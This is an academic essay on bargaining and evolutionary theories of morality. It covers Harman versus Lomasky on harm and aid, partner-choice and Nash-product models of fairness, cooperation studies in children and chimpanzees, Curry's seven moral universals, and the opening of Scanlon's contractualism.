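Harman's main evidence is that people generally treat the duty not to harm as much stricter than the duty to help, a judgement that is surprisingly hard to explain. For example, most people think it would be wrong for a doctor to cut up one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even though doctors have a duty to help their patients and more of them would live.

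In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, the philosopher Loren Lomasky quotes and attacks Harman's explanation of people's beliefs about harming and helping. Harman argues that people of very different wealth and strength have to live by the same principles. They can all accept a strict rule against harming one another because they all gain from it. An equally strict rule of mutual aid would mostly benefit the poor and the weak, who often need help and can seldom give much. The rich and the strong would do most of the helping and rarely need help themselves, so they would hold out for something less demanding. The compromise is a strict duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help, which is roughly what people believe in.

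Lomasky objects that if any duty of aid leaves the rich worse off, this explanation implies that they would reject even a weak one out of self-interest. Yet most people think the rich owe something to those in desperate need.

A defender of Harman could reply that the parties settle their duties as a package. The poor can refuse to respect a ban on harm, which protects the property of the rich, unless the rich also agree to give some help. Suppose the parties are choosing among three sets of terms, and tacit bargaining roughly follows the Nash solution, which selects the terms with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. The numbers here are invented.

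| Terms | Value to the rich | Value to the poor | Product if both fallbacks are 0 | Product if the fallback of the rich is −4 | Product if the fallback of the poor is −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harm only | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Ban on harm, weak duty of aid | 3 | 6 | 18 | 42 | 30 |
| Ban on harm, strong duty of aid | 1 | 9 | 9 | 45 | 13 |

With equal fallbacks, the weak duty of aid wins with a score of 18, against 16 and 9 for the other two options. The rich would prefer the ban alone, but they accept the weak duty as one of the concessions they make for peace. So Harman's explanation can survive this objection, as long as the poor are strong enough that the rich will concede something for their cooperation.

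Christopher New, whose argument Lomasky (1980) reports in *Relativism and Rights*, imagined a strong but poor man with a weak but rich neighbour. The strong man would lose by accepting a ban on harm, because he has little to fear from his neighbour and a good deal to take from him. Harman answered that wealth and strength usually go together, since "the rich can afford armies". Lomasky replies that the poor usually outnumber everyone else, and that numbers are a kind of strength too. If Lomasky is right, predicting which terms the parties would agree on requires knowing a lot about the particular society.

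Harman also pointed out that the duty not to harm covers only certain harms. A shopkeeper who raises his prices makes his customers worse off, but he doesn't harm them in the relevant sense. This fits the bargaining theory well, because people with things to sell are unlikely to have agreed to treat high prices as an injury. But Lomasky asks why infanticide should count as a forbidden harm, given that infants have nothing to bargain with. Harman could say that adults who love infants bargain for them, but he would then have to give up the assumption that the parties care only about their own welfare.

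Lomasky's other example, the doctor who could save five patients by cutting up a sixth, is more damaging because it is Harman's own. Organ failure strikes rich and poor about equally. Someone who knew only that he would be one of the six patients would have a five in six chance of being saved and a one in six chance of being cut up. Self-interested bargainers, whatever their wealth, should therefore agree more easily to share organs than income. Harman might answer that people bargain over simple rules they can easily check, and that nobody would go near a hospital that sometimes dismembered its patients. That seems plausible, but then a simple rule against killing is useful to everyone, and the inequality between rich and poor does not explain why it would be wrong for the doctor to operate.

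### Natural rights as a rival explanation

Lomasky thinks some alternatives to Harman's account are compatible with it. Robert Coburn had suggested, for example, that natural selection favours people who are strict about harm and relaxed about aid, but Lomasky notes that selection might produce this result through bargaining. Lomasky's own alternative comes from Locke. Each person has a life of his own to lead, and rights limit how far others may interfere with it. Harming someone is wrong because it interferes with that life, and helping him against his will can be wrong for the same reason.

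To show why a Lockean would reject a strong duty of aid, Lomasky considers the ratio of the recipient's benefit to the helper's loss. A duty of aid makes help compulsory once this ratio reaches some threshold. If the threshold were 50, the duty would apply in emergencies and rarely at other times. If it were close to 1, you would have to give up an afternoon worth 10 units to you whenever a stranger could get 11 units from your help. People would be on call to one another nearly all the time.

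Lomasky admits that a ban on harm also interferes with people's plans, so he has to show that it does so differently from a duty of aid. He argues that there are only so many ways to violate someone's rights, and a careful person can plan to avoid them all. But nobody can plan never to be needed, because that depends on what other people want and do. He adds that under a strong duty of aid, you would have no more reason to pursue your own goal than anyone else who could pursue it equally well, and it would then be unclear in what sense the goal was still yours.

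This explains the doctor case better than Harman's theory does, since the healthy patient has a life of his own and the doctor would be taking it from him. But Harman could also use the argument about planning, since bargainers with projects of their own would presumably want rules they could plan around. Lomasky also starts from the moral importance of separate lives, which is the sort of thing Harman wanted to explain. Lomasky concedes that he hasn't shown the Lockean view to be true, and says he only wanted to show that Harman has given no convincing reason to be a relativist.

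Harman (1980), in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, replied that the two theories are compatible, and even that relativism provides the only plausible foundation for natural rights. Lomasky finds this baffling. Harman himself defines natural rights as rights people have simply because they are people, whereas rights that come from a bargain belong to those who made it. If some rights were so attractive that any group would agree to them, the reasons for agreeing would justify the rights, and the bargaining would be redundant. Lomasky seems to be right about this, though it doesn't follow that natural rights exist.

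Later writers have looked for positions in between. Katharina Nieswandt argues that all rights exist by convention, but that one can accept this without becoming a cultural relativist. Valentini (2017), in *There are no natural rights*, grants that some duties are natural but holds that every moral right depends on a legal or conventional norm. On her view, people could have a duty not to hurt a stranger before any convention existed, but the stranger would have no right to demand that they keep it.

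### What should happen when the poor gain power

If Harman is right, the duty to help should become stricter when the poor gain bargaining power and weaker when they lose it. In the table, the strong duty of aid wins once the rich have 4 units to lose from a breakdown, and the duty of aid disappears when the poor have 4 units to lose. Lomasky's account gives no reason to expect this, because what people owe each other as separate individuals shouldn't depend on who can hurt whom, although what they *believe* they owe might.

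Some history seems to fit the prediction. In the decades around 1900, several European states introduced public pensions or health insurance while working men were winning the vote and joining unions. But this is weak evidence about morality, because a government can pass a pension law out of fear without anyone changing their mind about what they owe the poor. These countries were also getting richer, which made help easier to afford, and some people supported the new laws out of religious conviction or pity.

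A better test would be to ask people in societies of similar wealth what they think they owe to strangers, and see whether the answers vary with the power of the poor. The doctor case shows only that people are stricter about harm than about aid, which Harman and Lomasky can both explain. We can't tell from it whether that difference changes as power shifts.

### Terms that the strong imposed

Harman's compromise looks like the division by threat advantage that Rawls refused to call justice. Lomasky develops this complaint by arguing that it would be strange if morality rested on a convention that loses its authority once people see it clearly. Suppose a poor woman believes that harming people is much worse than leaving them unaided, then learns that people believe this only because the rich, long ago, could not be pressed into agreeing to help more. She will probably take the distinction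 less seriously.

Harman answered that this assumes "that moral relativism is false". A convinced relativist won't give up a moral belief just because it began as a compromise. Lomasky calls the answer circular, with some justice. Harman offered his theory as the best explanation of people's moral intuitions, and the intuition that forced terms lack authority is one of them, so he can't set it aside merely because it conflicts with the theory. The complaint does less damage to his claim about where our beliefs about harm and aid came from. They may well have come from unequal bargaining, even if knowing this gives us a reason to revise them.

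Harman holds that people can use some of the principles they accept to criticise others, and that they can judge foreign institutions by their own standards. He therefore does not hold that an arrangement is just whenever it matches a society's accepted principles. For example, everyone in a town might agree that a contract signed at gunpoint doesn't bind, yet also accept wages that workers take only because they would otherwise starve. A reformer can ask why the principle about contracts doesn't apply to the wages. Her criticism relies only on the town's existing morality, and if she persuades enough people, the terms will change.

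A reformer's position is harder if her opponents accept no principle she can appeal to. Slaveholders might have principles that govern their dealings with one another but give the people they enslave no protection. She can't accuse them of inconsistency, so she can only press for new terms. Harman and Thomson (1995), in *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity*, debate whether moral questions have objective answers. Harman compares moral disagreement to haggling over a house, where no price is correct in advance except relative to some framework. He had noticed earlier that people sometimes speak as if someone already shared a moral concern, hoping to get that person to share it. Parents do this with children, and politicians do it in speeches about restoring decency to government. Much of what reformers say is probably like this.

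But reformers usually believe that they are right before they have won. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) sets out a related objection from the philosopher Charles Stevenson. If moral judgements refer to the speaker's own standards, a person who calls abortion wrong and another who denies it may both be speaking the truth, although they plainly think they disagree. Stevenson's own view was that they have opposed attitudes rather than opposed beliefs. On that view, the reformer and the slaveholder really are in conflict, since they want different things to happen, but there is no fact about slavery for the slaveholder to be mistaken about. People who think that the slaveholder was mistaken, and would have been even if he had never lost, have good reason to reject Harman's theory on this point.

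### Whom a moral "ought" can reach

Harman asks readers to imagine that intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth. These beings have no concern for human life or happiness, and the fact that an action would hurt one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they *ought* not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them and think of them as terrible enemies whom we must drive off or even destroy.

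Harman's other main example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, whom the gang has taught since childhood to respect its members and despise everybody else. His job is to kill a bank manager called Bernard J. Ortcutt. Moral argument would only make him laugh. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say the employee ought not to kill Ortcutt.

Such statements are what Harman calls inner judgements, which are judgements that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. Harman thinks they imply that the agent has a reason to act and that the speaker endorses this reason. He writes their form as Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*), which means roughly that, given agent *A*'s motives *M* and the considerations *C*, the best reasons support action *D*. Speakers rarely mention *M*, because they assume that everyone in the conversation shares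 it. They do mention it when they don't share it themselves, as in "As a Christian you ought to turn the other cheek, but I intend to hit back". Harman suggests, though he can't prove it, that in ordinary moral talk *M* is the intention to keep to an agreement that others also intend to keep. The visitors have no such intention, so inner judgements don't apply to them.

Many other judgements still apply. We can say that it is terrible that the visitors kill people, and that it ought not to happen, because these judgements evaluate a situation without implying that the visitors have any reason to stop. We can call the gangster a criminal, and even say that his act was wrong, so long as we don't say that it was wrong *of him*. Harman thinks it similarly odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, because the judgement is too weak, and thinks that we would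 rather call him evil. He finds the same judgement less odd about Stalin, if one imagines that Stalin dreaded the killing and went ahead because he believed that the alternative was worse, since such a man would at least have felt the force of the objection.

Lomasky thinks the enormity of Hitler's crime is enough to explain why the remark sounds feeble. If a friend had just run over a pedestrian, it would be grotesque to tell him calmly that running people over is wrong, even though he is capable of caring about it. As for the gangster, Lomasky argues that lecturing him is pointless rather than meaningless. It is senseless to tell a station wagon that it ought not to have hit someone. But if you told the gangster that he ought to kill Ortcutt, he would understand and agree, and if that sentence makes sense, so does its denial. You might also say "he ought not to kill Ortcutt" to someone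 who hates murder but worries that the gangster has given his word. That would make sense, and might change the listener's mind.

This seems enough to refute the claim about misuse of language. But Harman can still say that the judgement makes sense and is false, because it credits the gangster with a reason he doesn't have. Whether he has one depends on whether reason alone can move people to act, as Kant believed, or whether they also need a suitable desire or intention. Harman acknowledges that he is assuming Kant was wrong, so the beings from outer space illustrate his view of reasons but do little to support it. In a later version, Harman makes them Martians whom none of our weapons can hurt, so that they don't even have fear as a reason to leave us alone. He offers this case as a test of whether someone is intuitively a relativist.

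Harman's assumption also means that he doesn't have to prove to the Foole that keeping covenants is rational, which Gauthier tried and failed to do. If the Foole never meant to keep them, Harman can admit that the Foole may have no moral reason to do so. The rest of us can still call the Foole a cheat, refuse to deal with him and lock him up.

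## Morality as an evolved means of cooperation

People who refuse to deal with cheats protect themselves and leave the cheats worse off. If our ancestors did this for long enough, those inclined to deal fairly would have had more partners, more food and more surviving children, and the inclination would have spread. People who reasoned like the Foole would have left fewer descendants, even if nobody persuaded them to change their minds. Natural selection would then have produced the inclination to deal fairly that Gauthier argued rational people would choose.

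Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, use this idea to solve an old puzzle about the social contract. People often behave as if they had bargained over the benefits and burdens of living together, yet no such bargain ever took place. The paper compares this to the way plants and animals look designed, although Darwin showed that their features can be explained without a designer.

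### Why offers settle near a fair share

Biologists used to explain cooperation between unrelated individuals mainly by retaliation. In the best-known models, two individuals play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each answers cheating with cheating. Baumard and colleagues call this partner control. It can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't determine how the partners divide what they produce. Someone with no other potential partner is better off with a tenth of the proceeds than with nothing, so very unequal divisions can last.

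Under partner choice, a dissatisfied partner leaves. Cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger reef fish, their clients, but sometimes cheat by eating the client's mucus. The client then swims away to another cleaner, and the cheat loses a customer even though the client isn't trying to punish it. Cleaners also behave better when another potential client is nearby.

The same freedom to leave could push human bargains towards equality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people work in pairs to produce 10 units of food. Chance decides which partner divides the food, and by custom the divider keeps 7.

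- Someone who is offered 3 can accept it or look for another partner. He will be the divider about half the time, so he can expect 5 from an average partnership. If finding a new partner costs him less than 2, he does better to walk away.
- People who refuse 3 therefore prosper more than people who accept it, and the habit of refusing spreads. Dividers who offer 3 start to find no takers.
- Offers rise until refusing them no longer pays. If new partners are easy to find, this happens close to 5.
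- A divider who gives away 7 has no trouble finding partners, but he keeps only 3 where others keep 5. His partners prosper at his expense, so his generosity doesn't spread.

In this account, the two sides divide things equally because they have equally good alternatives. Neither has to care about fairness, and the division is equal even if one side is stronger or a better haggler. Ana got 7 of the 10 units because she had the spare room and Ben had no equally good alternative. If Ben could find another flatmate as easily as she could find another home, they would be back to 5 each.

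When contributions differ, the same reasoning leads to proportional shares. If Ana has to do three units of work for every one of Ben's, she should receive three times as much. Otherwise, she would do better to play Ben's part in three other partnerships. A talented person can also expect more, because any partnership she joins will be productive.

*On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) tested this reasoning on a simulated population of 500, in which some individuals produced twice as much as others. Each individual inherited from its parent, with occasional mutations, how much it would offer a partner and the least it would accept. Those who gathered more resources had more offspring. At the start, everyone offered nothing and accepted anything. When new partners were quick to find, offers rose until a highly productive individual with a less productive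 partner received 66% of what the two produced together, which matched its contribution. The less productive partner got 33%, and equally productive partners got half each. When new partners were slow to find, offers stayed very low, and a less productive individual kept most of the proceeds if it was the one dividing them.

In this model, fairness depends on how easily people can leave a partner and on what information they have. Debove and colleagues let every individual know exactly what a potential partner would offer, but real people have to rely on experience and gossip.

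Anthropologists have found some societies where people can easily leave their group. Baumard and colleagues cite reports that Hadza camps in Tanzania constantly gain and lose members, and that an Inuit who disliked someone would often pitch his tent at the far end of the camp or move to another settlement. A quarrelsome man among the Chenchu of India could also move, but he had only two or three other groups to try, and if he was notorious, none might keep him for long. These reports show that foragers avoid bad company, but they are weaker evidence that this avoidance produced a preference for exactly proportional shares. Present-day foragers may also live differently from the people among whom morality evolved.

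Two commentaries on the theory suggest that fair exchange doesn't explain all of morality. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, argues that people also compete to be chosen by being generous. In the example above, a divider who gives away 6 loses a unit each time, but he may be chosen ahead of everyone who gives 5. Being chosen first is worth little when acceptable partners are plentiful and a lot when the best ones are scarce, so both accounts could be right in different conditions. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, objects that people often consider it fair to help those in need regardless of merit. Baumard and colleagues can explain some of this help as informal insurance. Everyone in a mutual fire-insurance company pays in and is better off for being covered, though few ever collect. But insurance covers misfortunes that could happen to any member, so it gives nobody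 a reason to cover a person who everyone knows will never be able to pay in.

### How reputation leads to a Nash product

André, Debove and colleagues (2022) turned partner choice into a more general and much bolder theory. It starts from the observation that in any dealing, people can take more now, but doing so makes them look like bad partners later. Le Pargneux explains in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) that people protect their reputation by making sure that others don't regret having cooperated with them. They therefore have to leave those partners better off than if the partners had spent their time on something else.

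In a two-player model, André and colleagues find that natural selection leads individuals to settle this trade-off by maximising a generalised Nash product, which is the Nash product with exponents. This is the formula that gave Ana 7 units and Ben 3 in the earlier example.

A far simpler model than theirs shows why a product might appear. Suppose Ana keeps *x* out of 10 units whenever she cooperates and leaves 10 − *x* for her partner, who would otherwise get nothing. Suppose also that the number of people willing to work with her is proportional to what she leaves them. Her total gain is her gain per partnership times her number of partnerships, so it is proportional to *x*(10 − *x*).

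| Ana keeps | Partner gets | Ana's total gain (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |

Ana does best at 5, which is the Nash solution, even though she considers only her own interests. Her partner's gain affects her choice because a larger gain attracts more partners.

The exponents reflect how strongly people respond to what she leaves them. If her number of partners grows only with the square root of that amount, she does best by keeping about 6.7. If it grows with the square, she should keep about 3.3. If partners could have earned 2 units elsewhere, and their number is proportional to what they gain beyond that, she does best by keeping 4 and leaving 6.

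In the dispute over symmetry, Gauthier had to show that reason itself requires equal treatment. An evolutionary theorist only has to predict that people will favour equal shares when their reputations and alternatives are roughly equal, but this prediction doesn't support equality when those are unequal.

André and colleagues infer from their result that morality is a general-purpose calculator of this bargaining solution, and they think it can explain judgements about property, violence, family, punishment and authority. This is a broad conclusion to draw from a model with two players. Natural selection might instead have given people a few simple habits, such as splitting things equally and returning favours, which come close to the same answers in common situations. The model shows which behaviour would have been advantageous, but many different kinds of mind could produce that behaviour.

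The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks fairness has a different function. People who deal with each other repeatedly can settle into many stable patterns, and he thinks fairness norms evolved as a way of choosing among the efficient ones. In Le Pargneux's summary, people who judge fairness are implicitly working out what they would agree to if their identities would be reshuffled afterwards, much as they would behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. But culture determines how they weigh one person's gains against another's, and the results favour people who do well under existing arrangements. Fairness in Binmore's account therefore partly reflects past power, which makes his view closer to Harman's than the veil might suggest.

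### Sharing after joint work

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with apes, argues in his interdependence hypothesis that early humans came to rely on food they could get only by working together. Someone who can't hunt alone has a stake in his partner's welfare, because he will need the partner again. Tomasello thinks that people first developed a sense of what partners owe each other and later extended it to whole groups with shared norms.

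If Tomasello is right, people should share more evenly after working together than after a windfall, and apes that mostly find food separately should not. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), including Tomasello, tested this in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*. Pairs of two- or three-year-olds faced a board that came within reach only if both pulled on a rope. Each end of the board held two small toys, but as the children pulled, one toy rolled across, leaving one child with three and the other with one. In other trials, the children did no work and found the toys already split three to one. The child with three toys made one available to the other more often when they had pulled together than when they had found the toys.

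The lucky child may have shared only because the extra toy seemed to belong to the other child already. A second study therefore started with all four toys in one bunch. It also added a condition in which each child pulled a separate rope. Three-year-olds still shared most after joint work, but two-year-olds shared at about the same rate in every condition. The lucky children might also have shared for fear that their partners would stop pulling in later rounds, so in a third study three-year-olds played only once, after confirming that they understood there were no more toys. Nine of twelve pairs evened up the shares after joint work, compared with three of twelve after working side by side.

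Hamann and her colleagues gave twelve chimpanzees a similar task with grapes, one of which rolled onto a see-saw between the two animals. When either animal could tip the see-saw, the unlucky one grabbed the grape in 63% of trials, and the lucky one never tipped it across. When only the lucky one could tip the see-saw, it took the grape in 98% of trials. In the last version, the lucky one couldn't get the grape but could send it to its partner, and did so in 17% of trials. Whether the two had worked together made no difference in any version. Melis, Schneider and Tomasello (2011), in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, share food in the same way*, also found that working together didn't change how captive chimpanzees shared.

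The contrast between the species is striking, but its cause is less clear. By the time children are three, adults have often told them to share, and the two-year-olds' mixed results leave open the possibility that sharing is learned. A marble may also be easier to give up than a grape. Hamann and colleagues claim only "indirect support" for their evolutionary explanation. The anthropologist Kim Hill told Science News, in *Kids share, chimps stash*, that the finding was very important, but pointed out that modern foragers often share by trading, say, berries for firewood rather than by dividing the results of one joint task. Both children also always did the same amount of work, so the experiment can't show whether they were sharing equally or in proportion to their work.

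### Seven kinds of cooperation

Fair division is only part of morality. People also praise loyalty, courage and obedience, which don't look like ways of splitting a surplus. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that all of these are solutions to problems of cooperation, and that there are several such problems. He identifies them with the theory of non-zero-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, list seven kinds of behaviour that the theory expects people everywhere to consider good:

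- helping kin, because relatives share genes, so a disposition to help them can spread even if it costs the helper;
- helping one's group, because people who gain from acting together have to coordinate;
- reciprocating, which makes it possible to exchange favours over time;
- being brave, since a show of strength can settle a contest without a fight;
- deferring to superiors, which spares the weaker side a fight it would lose;
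- dividing disputed resources, so that nobody wastes effort fighting over them;
- respecting prior possession, which settles who gets something when it can't usefully be divided.

Deference fits poorly with partner choice, which makes strength irrelevant as long as the weaker party can leave. Curry considers giving way to the strong a moral solution because it avoids a fight that would hurt both sides. This is close to Glaucon's idea that justice is a compromise for people who can't win. André and colleagues think their single bargaining formula can also explain obedience to authorities. They would presumably have to show that people respect superiors mainly when they get something in return, and resent those who merely dominate. Evidence on whether people do this would help decide between the two theories.

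To find out whether people approve of all seven behaviours, Curry and colleagues examined ethnographies of sixty societies. Each society was the subject of at least 1,200 pages of description, according to a passage from Whitehouse's book *Inheritance* in Vridar's *Universals of morality without god* (2024). Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* gives the number of sources as over 600. Coders read the passages about ethics and recorded whether people in that society regarded each behaviour as good or bad. Of the 962 verdicts they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where one account described open theft as admirable because it showed that the thief feared nobody. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world.

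In *Moral universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each of the seven kinds and used software to count those words in ethnographic passages about morality. Most of the seven again appeared in most societies, with small differences between regions and between ways of making a living. Software can cover far more text than human coders can, but word counts indicate what a passage is about more reliably than what the people in it approve of.

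These results are strong evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit. If any society generally condemned people for returning favours or helping their families, the studies would probably have found it. But Curry goes much further, writing in an article for ProSocial World (2018) that morality is "always and everywhere a cooperative phenomenon". Whitehouse holds that every act people judge morally breaks one or more of the seven principles. The two studies could not establish either claim, because they searched for the seven kinds of cooperation and did not measure how much moral talk falls outside them. For example, a society could approve of all seven and care just as much about forbidden foods.

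The studies do not show which duty takes priority when two conflict. A judge whose nephew is on trial has to choose between helping kin and treating both sides fairly, and two societies could accept the same list of duties but disagree about what the judge should do. The studies also do not show how much of the agreement people inherited and how much they worked out independently in each place, since people who face the same problems may well invent the same rules.

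Any theory that morality evolved for cooperation has trouble explaining why many societies condemn harmless pleasures such as gluttony, drinking and even dancing. Psychologists have usually attributed this condemnation to feelings about purity that evolved for other purposes. Fitouchi, André and Baumard argue in *Moral disciplining* that it serves cooperation. Cooperating means giving up immediate gains for later ones, which takes self-control, and puritans think that indulgence weakens self-control and so makes people more likely to cheat. This is plausible for drunkenness but less so for rules about which animals are unclean. If people condemn dancing just as strongly when they don't expect dancers to be unreliable, the theory is wrong about dancing. Without tests like that, almost any rule could count as cooperative, since one can nearly always imagine a benefit to somebody.

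### Dividing a cake without thinking about fairness

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used evolutionary game theory to ask how a norm of equal division could arise among people who simply copy successful behavior. In *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, Volkov (2026) describes a version of Skyrms's best-known game. Two people each demand a share of a cake worth 10. If their demands total 10 or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Meek players demand 3, fair players 5 and greedy players 7.

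Classical game theory can't single out the equal division. Two fair players are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing his demand alone, but a meek player and a greedy one are too. Skyrms supposed instead that people meet at random and that strategies spread when they earn more than average. Each strategy's payoff then depends on the mix of strategies in the population.

| Meek, fair and greedy players | Average for meek | Average for fair | Average for greedy |
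|---|---|---|---|
| A third each | 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50%, 10%, 40% | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

In the first population, greedy players keep meeting people whose demands clash with theirs, so they decline while fair players do better and better, until everyone demands half. Volkov reports that most starting mixes end this way. In the second population, greedy players thrive on the many meek ones, and the population settles at about 43% meek and 57% greedy. Everyone then averages 3 instead of 5, but a lone fair player would average only about 2.1, so fairness can't spread. The model makes equal division likely, but it also shows how a population could get stuck without it.

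Evolutionary models don't always favour equality either. Justin Bruner applied one to a version of the case of Matthew and Luke, the two musicians who disturb each other. If both play, Matthew gets 0 and Luke gets 1. If only Matthew plays, he gets 4 and Luke gets 3. If only Luke plays, Matthew gets 3 and Luke gets 4. The Nash product multiplies the two players' gains over what they get when both play, so it is 4 × 2, or 8, when only Matthew plays and 3 × 3, or 9, when only Luke does. Volkov reports that the population most likely ends up at the outcome with the higher product, where the Matthews give up playing altogether.

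### Whether the models explain morality

A model in which everyone ends up demanding half may still not explain morality. Justin D'Arms objected that Skyrms's players only behave in a certain way, whereas moral people also feel guilt and blame each other. Bees make sacrifices for the hive, but people don't consider them moral. Guilt also seems unnecessary in the model, since a player who demands too much can learn from his losses alone. If real people need guilt to keep them fair, the model's explanation of fairness is incomplete.

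Models of how cooperation evolves represent agents' behaviour without showing whether they have moral feelings. A modeller can label a strategy "punish", but the computer only follows a rule that lowers another player's score. Volkov illustrates the problem by imagining people who recite their strategies every morning and follow them for profit, with no moral feelings. The models would fit that world as well as they fit ours. J. McKenzie Alexander, who built many such models, came to think that the problem has no solution.

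Volkov replies that the critics haven't said which part of morality is missing. He proposes a definition on which moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions such as guilt and anger. Psychologists often describe an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines people to do. Guilt, for example, follows from doing wrong and inclines people to make amends. A programmer can write such a disposition into a model separately from the act, so that anger can incline an agent to punish without the agent doing so.

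As a demonstration, Volkov simulated 200 agents in a network who played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Some had a disposition to anger. They lost something extra when another player cheated them, and they sometimes accepted a loss to punish the cheat because punishing gave them satisfaction. In one setting, agents with this disposition persisted even though some of them cheated. By his definition, these cheats are still moral agents because they have the relevant emotion and act against it.

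This answers Alexander's claim that no model could represent anything beyond behaviour. It doesn't yet explain how morality evolved, and Volkov calls his own model of anger "woefully bad". Anger at being cheated also seems too little to count as moral, since a person may feel it only on his own behalf. A more specific problem is that agents change type by comparing payoffs, which Volkov treats as a stand-in for natural selection, and those payoffs appear to include the pleasure of revenge. In one setting, a punisher gains 2 units of satisfaction and gives up 0.5. Pleasure alone doesn't produce descendants, so an evolutionary explanation has to show that angry individuals did better in food, safety or partners.

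### What evolved and what people want

The interests of genes can differ from those of the individual who carries them, and both can differ from the individual's motives. A gene's "interests" are shorthand for the fact that a genetic variant becomes more common if its effects help copies of it survive. Those effects can harm the individual, as when a mother dies saving three of her children. She wants the children to live, and need not be thinking about her genes or her own survival.

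Fairness can work the same way, even if the fair person benefits on average. Baumard and colleagues ask readers to imagine choosing between two partners with equally good records. One respects other people's interests only when doing so serves his own, while the other thinks it right to respect them. The sincere partner is the better choice, because she is less likely to cheat when she could get away with it. So natural selection should have favoured people who could tell the two apart, and then people who were sincere.

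A clever hypocrite who cheats only when it looks safe can still do worse than a sincere person. Suppose he takes ten such chances, each worth 2 units, and is caught once. He gains at most 20 and loses a partnership worth 30. The sincere person gives up the 20 but keeps the partnership, so she does better, even though she could have cheated undetected on nine of the ten occasions. If he were caught only once in twenty times, he would gain nearly 40 and do better than she does, which may be why some hypocrites still exist.

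People also look for motives behind good behaviour. Baumard and colleagues describe an experiment by Philip Tetlock and others about a hospital administrator who could save either a boy's life or a million dollars. Participants approved most when he chose the boy at once. They were outraged if he took a long time to decide, even if he eventually chose the boy, presumably because the delay showed that he had been tempted.

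This account also explains how constrained maximisers first became common, which Gauthier's theory couldn't do. Baumard and colleagues propose two steps. First, partner choice makes calculating egoists share fairly, because unfair ones lose their partners. Second, a sincerely fair person who appears among them has an advantage even if she is the only one, because everyone is already looking for reliable partners and she is more reliable than the rest. The second step works only if others can recognise her sincerity at least some of the time, which was also the weak point in Gauthier's argument.

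Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, describe another route, which doesn't need repeated dealings. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who only calculates her own gain will accept a very small offer. Someone known to refuse insulting offers out of anger will tend to receive better ones, though she loses money whenever she has to act on that anger. Akdeniz and van Veelen think that commitments of this kind can explain honesty, sincerity and vengefulness.

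In both accounts, the disposition works because the person doesn't treat it as a means to an end. André and colleagues suggest that people work out their duty by asking what an onlooker would think, even when no one is looking. So someone who cheats because he is alone can still know he is doing wrong. His reputation explains why he has this sense of duty, but he feels that he owes his partner a fair share.

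## Morality as what we can justify to one another

Someone who takes more than a fair share usually feels that he owes his partner an explanation. "I could get away with it" is not a good enough explanation, even if it is true, because it gives the partner no reason to accept less. T. M. Scanlon bases his account of right and wrong on this demand for justification. He thinks people should keep to fair terms, whether or not they benefit, because they owe it to one another to act in ways they can justify.

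In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets having called his view contractualism. The name suggests that morality rests on an actual or imagined agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. What people actually accept can be a poor guide to those reasons. Suikkanen points out in *Contractualism* that some people think so little of their own interests that they don't object to bad treatment, and that their consent doesn't make it right.

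### The test of reasonable rejection

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". In the 1982 essay that introduced the idea, he counted a weak bargaining position as a kind of force, so someone who settles for less because the other side can hold out longer has not made an unforced agreement.

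In simplified form, the test has five steps.

1. State the principles that might govern acts of this kind, such as one that permits them and one that forbids them.
2. Work out what life would be like for people in each position if everyone generally accepted each principle. Count the effects of repeated acts, and the security of knowing how others will behave.
3. Find the objections people could make because of what each principle does to their own lives. Nobody may object that an act is wrong, since the test has to settle that, and nobody may add other people's burdens to her own.
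4. Compare the strongest objections to each principle, one person against one person. Nobody can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative gives someone else a stronger objection.
5. Judge the act wrong if the principles that survive forbid it.

Scanlon illustrates the ban on adding up burdens with the case of Jones. During a World Cup match, equipment in a television transmitter room falls on Jones and gives him agonising electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would each lose a little pleasure, but none of them has an objection nearly as strong as his, so the broadcaster must rescue him.

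### When a profitable bargain is unjustifiable

Suppose a herder's well dries up in a drought. He has 30 goats, and his family needs about 20 to live on. His neighbour has 200 goats and the only other well, which holds more water than she can use. To water his herd until the rains come, she would have to do work worth one goat. Without her water, all his goats will die.

| Price of the water | Her net gain | Goats he keeps |
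|---|---|---|
| 25 goats | 24 | 5 |
| 15 goats | 14 | 15 |
| 3 goats | 2 | 27 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Both gain at any of the three prices. If she holds out for 25, he will pay it, because five goats are better than none. If every goat is worth the same to whoever has it, the Nash solution and Gauthier's rule of minimax relative concession both put the price at about 15. Gauthier's proviso doesn't lower it further, since she did nothing to dry up his well.

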